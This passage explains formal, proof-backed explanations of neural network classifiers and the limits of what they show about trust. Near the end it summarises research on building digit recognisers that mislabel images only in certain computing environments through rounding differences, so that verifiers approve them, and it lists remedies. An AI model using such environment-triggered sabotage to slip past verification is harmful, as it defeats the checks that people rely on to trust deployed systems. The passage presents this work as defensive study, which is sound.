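Plots of two features at a time are easier to understand, but they can mislead. A slice fixes the other 11 features at the patient's values, so it is accurate for that patient but doesn't apply to anyone whose other values differ. A projection shades every pair of values that satisfies the formula for at least one setting of the other features. Someone who finds their age and cholesterol in the shaded area might think the label is guaranteed, although it also depends on their other measurements.

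Even an accurate plot describes only the network's behavior, which may not match the disease. In one plot in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, the label changes to "high risk" as age rises and blood pressure falls. The paper presents this relation as resembling the real world, but high blood pressure, rather than low, is a well-known risk factor for heart attacks.

### Rules about neurons instead of pixels

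None of these forms works well for images. The experiments described earlier often fixed hundreds of pixels, and nobody can write down a constraint that separates realistic images from noise. Distance-restricted rules may not cover any other real image. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a handwritten 1. The most similar of about 6,000 other training images of a 1 differs from it by 53% of the brightness range in at least one pixel, but changes of 20% are enough to make the network give a different label.

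They therefore use activation patterns like those that Prophecy finds, which are rules about which hidden neurons are active or inactive. In the small ReLU network, the pattern "h₂ is inactive" guarantees the label c₁ because h₁ can't be negative. This short condition holds whenever x₂ is at most x₁ + x₃, a region with a sloping boundary that covers five-sixths of the domain.

To find a minimal pattern, Geng and colleagues start with the neuron states that nearly all training images of a class share, then run the deletion loop on neurons instead of pixels. Verification proves that the network gives the label to every input in the tested region that produces the pattern. It doesn't prove that the label is correct, since a meaningless image could produce the same pattern. Verification is infeasible for VGG-19, a large image network, so they use gradients and altered images that change the label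 to estimate, without proof, which neurons matter.

The rule "h₂ is inactive" is understandable only because h₂ has a simple formula. In an image network, a list of neurons may mean even less to a reader than a list of pixels. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, try to solve this with a method called NeuroLogic. It works in three steps:

1. Find the neurons that behave consistently for each class, then the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to them.
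2. Choose a threshold for each of those contributing neurons, so that "above the threshold" becomes a yes-or-no condition, and fit rules to the data using these conditions.
3. Work out what each condition means. For image networks, the program finds regions of an image whose removal makes the condition false, and people name what they see in them.

One resulting rule for ResNet, a widely used image network, relates the label "dog" to a nose, legs and ears. This is the most readable rule in this section, but it has the weakest guarantee. The rule is fitted to data, so it may have exceptions, and the names of its conditions depend on human judgement. Other dark, round shapes might also satisfy the condition that people call "nose".

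### Proving that part of a network is enough

A circuit is a small group of components that reproduces a network's behaviour. Researchers usually test one by setting the other components to fixed values, such as zero, and comparing its outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a proof. A verifier checks that, for every input within a distance epsilon of the chosen ones, the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by no more than a set tolerance.

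They removed components one at a time, first with sampling as the test and then with the verifier. The components are neurons for MNIST and filters (groups of neurons that share weights) for the other datasets. TaxiNet is the aircraft taxiing task.

| Dataset | Circuit size, sampling | Sampled circuits that pass the verifier | Circuit size, proof | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
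| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits always passed and had only about one to three more components on average.

The removal loop doesn't always find a minimal circuit. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its three components output 1. One component copies x₂, and the other two both copy x₁. The copies of x₁ cancel, so the network's output always equals x₂. Removing any single component changes the output for some inputs, so the loop keeps all three, even though removing both copies of x₁ together would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding components never breaks a working circuit if the circuit also has to keep working when the removed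 components take any value from a suitable range. The loop then does find a minimal circuit.

A proved circuit shows which parts of the network are enough to reproduce its output near certain inputs. It doesn't give a rule about the input features or show what any component detects, so someone still has to interpret it.

### Testing explanations on people

There appears to be no published user study of minimal sufficient sets, inflated explanations or space explanations that come with a proof. Researchers instead compare explanations by the number of features or inequalities, the volume covered and the computing time, and show example images. Leopardi and colleagues describe their summaries as useful to physicians but didn't test them with physicians.

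*VisionLogic* (2025), which explains image classifiers through visual concepts, includes a study whose design would also suit exact rules. Participants first see images with the model's predictions and explanations for those predictions. They then see new images without explanations and are instructed to predict the model's output rather than the correct answer. This tests whether an explanation helps people anticipate the model, not whether they like or trust it.

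For exact rules, such a study would need to include inputs that don't match the rule. If a rule guarantees "high risk" for patients over 60 with high cholesterol, participants should be able to predict the label of every patient who meets both conditions. The rule gives them no information about a 50-year-old, but some may assume the label is "low risk". Others may conclude that blood pressure never matters because the rule doesn't mention it. Both conclusions can be wrong even though the rule is exact, and a study that tested only matching patients would miss these mistakes.

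## What do exact rules show about whether a classifier can be trusted?

Exact rules are better at exposing a classifier's faults than at showing that it deserves trust. If a proved rule is absurd, the network has a fault. Even if the rule is sensible, the network may mishandle inputs the rule doesn't cover, its labels may be wrong, or the deployed software may differ from the network in the proof.

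### A digit recogniser that needs three pixels

Shi and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in black-and-white 16 × 16-pixel images, with the ink in white. It was 98.74% accurate. They compiled it into a sentential decision diagram with 5,900 nodes and used the diagram to find smallest sufficient sets.

For one image of a 0, the smallest set contained three white pixels. Whenever these three are white, the network labels the image 0, whatever the other 253 pixels show. The rule covers one-eighth of all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, including many that look nothing like a 0. Shi and colleagues drew one of these by keeping the three pixels white and filling in the rest to look like a 1, and the network labelled it 0. For an image of a 1, fixing some patches of black pixels at the sides and two white pixels in the centre was enough to guarantee the label 1, so they could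 draw a 0 around those pixels that the network labelled 1. Other pairs of digits gave similar results.

The network can follow this rule and still score high accuracy because the test set contains only ordinary handwriting. A handwritten 1 is a narrow stroke, so presumably very few test images of a 1 have ink in all three places. Other methods can also find images that fool a network, but usually one at a time, whereas the proof gives a recipe that works for every image with those three pixels inked.

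The diagram also showed that, for most pixels, changing black to white can only move the answer in one direction, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the network's behaviour is fairly simple. Other pixels never affect the answer, which test accuracy doesn't reveal. The filters move across the image in steps that leave out the last three rows and columns, so 87 of the 256 pixels can't influence the output. Another block of pixels, closer to the middle, has no effect because only one filter reads it and the output doesn't depend on that filter.

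A proof that a feature never affects a classifier's output can also be reassuring. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's sex never changes its model's decision, but this wouldn't rule out indirect discrimination, because other features, such as occupation, can be correlated with sex.

### Two networks with similar accuracy

Shi and colleagues also trained two networks to tell 1s from 2s. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights. To compare their robustness, the researchers measured the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the label.

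| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Flips needed for the most robust image | 27 | 13 |

The averages over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images are exact, although nobody could run the networks on that many. The algorithm starts with all images that have a given label and removes those whose label a single flip can change. It then removes every image that a single flip would take out of the remaining set, which gives the images that need two flips to change their label. It repeats this step until no images are left. The diagram makes it easy to count the images removed at each step.

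Both networks need fewer flips to change their label on test images than on all possible images. Net 1 needs 3.3 times as many flips as Net 2 on all images, but only 1.7 times as many on test images. The main reason is probably that nearly all possible images are random noise, with about half their pixels white. Suppose a classifier labels a 100-pixel image "2" when at least 20 pixels are white. A noise image with 50 white pixels needs 31 flips to change its label, but a thin drawing with 25 needs only six.

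Net 1's average supports this explanation. A theorem that Lawrence Harper published in 1966 implies that the average can't exceed about seven flips if a network divides all 256-pixel images evenly between two labels. An average of 11.77 is possible only if more than 90% of all images get the same label, so Net 1 must give most noise images the same label, and many of them are far from any image with the other label. Real 1s and 2s mostly get different labels, so the boundary between the labels has to pass between them.

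For someone choosing between the networks, the test-image averages are more relevant, and they still favour Net 1. But averages can hide the weakest cases. In Net 2, flipping a single pixel was enough to change the label of some test images. (Random damage to an image is less dangerous than these counts suggest, because it would have to hit the right pixels.)

### Confident answers from a few pixels

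Proofs of this kind are infeasible for large image networks, but a test that needs less computation reveals similar behaviour. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced sufficient input subsets. Each is a small group of features that keeps the network's confidence in its label above a chosen threshold when every other feature is masked, usually by replacing it with its average value in the data.

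To find a subset, the method masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Once all are masked, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. It then sets this subset aside and repeats the search on the remaining features until they can no longer support the decision. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any design.

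Masking tries only one set of values for the masked features, so it cannot prove that those features are unnecessary. In the small ReLU network from the earlier sections, suppose each of the three features averages 2 in the data. The input (1, 1, 3) and the fully masked input (2, 2, 2) both have the label c₁, so by this test no feature is needed. But the label at (0, 4, 0) is c₂, and an exact rule for the original input has to fix two features. When the average input gets the same decision as the original, the method reports no subset because it treats the decision as a kind of default.

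In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues applied the idea to much larger networks. They kept the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image that best preserved the network's confidence and masked the rest. ResNet18, a standard network, labelled 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of full images. With a random 5% of pixels, it did no better than chance (10%). Four people averaged 19.2% accuracy on 100 of the masked images, although people classify about 94% of full images correctly.

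Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases like this, where pixels that mean nothing to people serve as strong evidence for a label in a network. In photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection, the subsets of pixels were often near the edges. The subset for a pizza was mainly the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and the subset for a traffic light was sky.

A mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may just be an odd reaction to an unusual input. To address this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5% subsets. These networks classified subsets of test images with about 95% accuracy, so the subsets contain information that generalises. This doesn't fully rule out the concern, because the original network's decision determined which pixels the method kept. If the method tended to keep the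 upper pixels for ships and the lower ones for dogs, a new network could learn the labels from the positions alone.

Shortcuts like these can be perfectly reliable within a dataset. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had included rulers when they already suspected cancer, so a ruler predicted cancer in the test data. An exact rule such as "if there is a ruler, the label is cancer" would have looked correct in testing but been useless for patients whom no dermatologist had examined.

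### Explanation size as a warning sign

The number of pixels in a proved explanation can also indicate whether the label is probably wrong. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the average size of minimal sufficient sets for correct and incorrect labels, using two small digit recognisers and an epsilon of 5%. One network had adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images to the training data. The averages exclude images for which no pixel needed fixing.

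| Network and test images | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 177 pixels | 399 pixels |
| Ordinary training, misleading images | 466 pixels | 562 pixels |
| Adversarial training, original images | 128 pixels | 311 pixels |
| Adversarial training, misleading images | 299 pixels | 536 pixels |

A large set means that many pixels must stay fixed to keep small changes from altering the label, so the image is probably close to the boundary with another label, where errors are more common. However, no single cut-off in set size separates correct labels from wrong ones. For the ordinary network, correctly labelled misleading images have larger sets on average than wrongly labelled original images.

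In an earlier version of the work, Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect wrong labels from the size of the set and the network's confidence. It was right for 82% of digits and 73% of traffic signs. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because half of the images they collected had wrong labels. Errors are much rarer in normal use, so most warnings could be false. If a network is right 94% of the time and the detector is 82% accurate for both correct and incorrect labels, about 22% of images would trigger a warning, and more than three-quarters of those warnings would be false alarms.

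The size of the set was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave a digit recogniser 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all in greyscale and at the same size. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger set than a randomly chosen digit 93% of the time, and a traffic sign did 98% of the time. Both figures were higher than those for the network's confidence. But traffic signs are easy to distinguish from digits, and a more realistic test would use unfamiliar handwriting. Computing a set for this network took more than 40 seconds on average, whereas confidence is available as soon as the network has run. Wu and colleagues state that they didn't aim to beat the best existing detectors.

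Carter and colleagues found the opposite in masking experiments, where misclassified images had smaller sufficient input subsets than correctly classified ones. The two results are compatible because the two kinds of set measure different things. A large proved set indicates that small changes to many pixels could alter the label, while a small masked subset indicates that a few pixels on a blank background are enough for a high-confidence prediction. A short explanation can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on which method produced it.

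### Checking a diagnostic model against a clinical rule

For some conditions, clinicians have a rule that settles the diagnosis, such as a symptom that is always enough for a positive result. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use minimal sufficient sets to check whether a model reasons in the same way. They apply their method to data on breast cancer, heart disease and mental health. For each patient with the critical symptom, the audit works as follows:

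1. If the model's diagnosis is negative, record a misclassification.
2. If it is positive, look for a minimal sufficient set that doesn't include the symptom.
3. If there is one, record a misalignment, because the model could have reached the diagnosis without the symptom. Otherwise, count the patient as aligned.

The audit can find problems that an accuracy score doesn't show, such as a correct diagnosis that doesn't depend on the decisive symptom. But it can also flag a model that follows the clinical rule perfectly. Suppose a model gives a positive diagnosis if the patient has the decisive symptom, or if two blood tests are both abnormal. This model always gives a positive diagnosis when the symptom is present. But for a patient with all three findings, the two blood tests form a minimal sufficient set by themselves, so the audit records a misalignment.

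The audit can also pass a model that breaks the rule. If a model requires both the symptom and an age over 40, every minimal sufficient set for a 60-year-old with the symptom includes the symptom, so the audit counts this patient as aligned. It would detect the fault only if the data included a patient aged 40 or younger with the symptom.

A more direct check would treat the clinical rule, "If the patient has this symptom, the diagnosis is positive," as a proposed decision rule. One verifier call can then prove that the model follows the rule for every possible patient or return a counterexample. This check would pass the model with the blood tests and fail the one with the age requirement. Sonna and Grastien's audit instead tests whether the model can reach the same diagnosis in other ways.

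Sonna and Grastien suggest looking for critical properties in the training data if no clinician is available. A candidate must never occur in a patient with a negative diagnosis, and they warn that candidates found this way need careful validation. If none of the harmless moles in a dataset were photographed with a ruler, "there is a ruler" would qualify as a critical property, and relying on it would count in a model's favor in the audit.

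### An aircraft on a taxiway

In more recent work on aircraft taxiing, Wu and colleagues computed explanations for a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway. With an epsilon of 1%, the average explanation had 91 pixels and took a little over six minutes to compute, compared with 150 pixels and about twelve minutes for the original VeriX method on the same network.

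This network outputs a distance rather than a label, so the proof guarantees only that the estimate changes by no more than a chosen amount. The estimate can still be wrong. If the network is three metres off for the original image, it will be about three metres off for every image the rule covers.

Some of FAME's developers work at Airbus, which suggests the aviation industry is interested in these methods. However, Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME only on standard image datasets, so their results don't show whether any aircraft system is safe.

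### Four claims about a classifier

People who call a classifier "verified" or "trustworthy" may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a proved rule contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is true of the network | A completed proof, or a full table of inputs | Establishes the claim within the stated domain |
| The rule is right about the world | Correct labels from data or experts | States the network's behaviour precisely enough to check |
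| The network is robust | Proofs that relevant changes don't alter the label, for enough realistic inputs | Covers only changes to the free features |
| The deployed system is safe | Tests of the whole system, including its sensors, software, users and the consequences of errors | Supports one part of the argument |

The three-pixel rule accurately describes how the digit recogniser behaves, but it is wrong about handwriting. A rule can be checked against the world by looking at real cases that match it. If a clinical model labels everyone over 60 with high cholesterol "high risk", a hospital can find out how many such patients became ill. The hospital doesn't need to check that the model applies the rule consistently, because the proof establishes that, but the proof doesn't show whether these patients are in fact at high risk.

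Robustness can conflict with correctness. The three-pixel rule guarantees that the label stays the same however much the other 253 pixels change. This makes the classifier extremely stable, but also wrong when those changes turn a 0 into a 1. Most work on robustness avoids this problem by considering only small changes, which shouldn't alter the correct answer.

However, the small changes a proof covers have to match the changes that matter in practice. Wu and colleagues also explained a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In a sentence praising "one of the more intelligent children's movies", keeping the words "intelligent" and "movies" fixed guaranteed a positive label, as long as the numbers representing each of the other words changed only slightly. Replacing "more" with "less" would reverse the meaning, but the proof probably doesn't cover that replacement.

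A rule about the label also doesn't guarantee the network's confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) makes this point about boosted trees, but it also applies to neural networks. Suppose a risk model labels a patient "high risk" with 98% confidence, and age and blood pressure form a minimal sufficient set for that label. Another patient with the same two values must get the same label, but the confidence could be 51%. If doctors start treatment immediately when confidence is above 90% and order more tests when it is lower, the two patients will receive different care even though the same exact rule covers both.

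### When the deployed system differs from the proved network

A rule that is exact for a network can still fail in the system that uses it, because the proof usually covers only the calculation from the network's inputs to its outputs. It often leaves out preprocessing, the steps that turn raw data into those inputs. For example, Shi and colleagues converted greyscale scans to black and white before training, so the rule "these three pixels are white" describes the converted image. A scanner with a different brightness threshold could produce different pixels from the same page.

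In a clinical system, the equivalent mistake might involve units. A blood glucose level of 5 millimoles per litre is the same as 90 milligrams per decilitre. If a network expects the first unit and a laboratory sends the second, a normal result will look extremely high. Any rule about glucose will still hold for the number the network receives, but not for the patient's actual glucose level. A proof can include simple preprocessing steps, such as unit conversions and brightness thresholds, as extra constraints. The rule's condition then applies to the raw measurement, but someone still has to check that the measurement arrives in the expected form.

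The network may also change before the proof. Shi and colleagues trained their networks with smooth activation functions and then replaced these with steps, so the rules describe the step version. Similarly, when a neuron's weights are rounded to shrink its diagram, the rules describe the rounded neuron, although rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. Single neurons that distinguished 0s from 1s were 98.6% accurate on average with two decimal digits and about 97.8% with one. Boumazouza and colleagues note that rules proved for a surrogate, a simpler classifier that imitates the network, may not hold for the network.

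Rounding can make a deployed network behave differently from the verified one even if their weights are identical. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs the system handles at once.

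Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that someone could exploit rounding differences between computing environments. They built digit recognisers that work normally in some environments and mislabel almost every image in others. Every verifier they tested wrongly approved at least some of the sabotaged networks. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only when two labels are almost tied. One remedy is to prove that the winning label leads by more than any possible rounding error. Another, suggested by Szász and colleagues, is to fix the order and precision of the calculations and have the verifier follow them exactly. Binarised networks largely avoid the problem because computers can add small whole numbers exactly in any order.

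Retraining produces a new network, so earlier proofs no longer apply. Net 1 and Net 2 show how much can change when only the starting weights differ. Larger networks also differed in the masking experiments, where a ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of the images reduced to its own 5% subsets, but another ResNet18 trained on the same data correctly labelled only 25.8% of them. A hospital that updates its risk model every few months would have to prove its rules again each time. The old rules are still useful as candidates, since checking each one takes a single verifier call. If a rule fails, the counterexample is a patient profile that the old and new models label differently.
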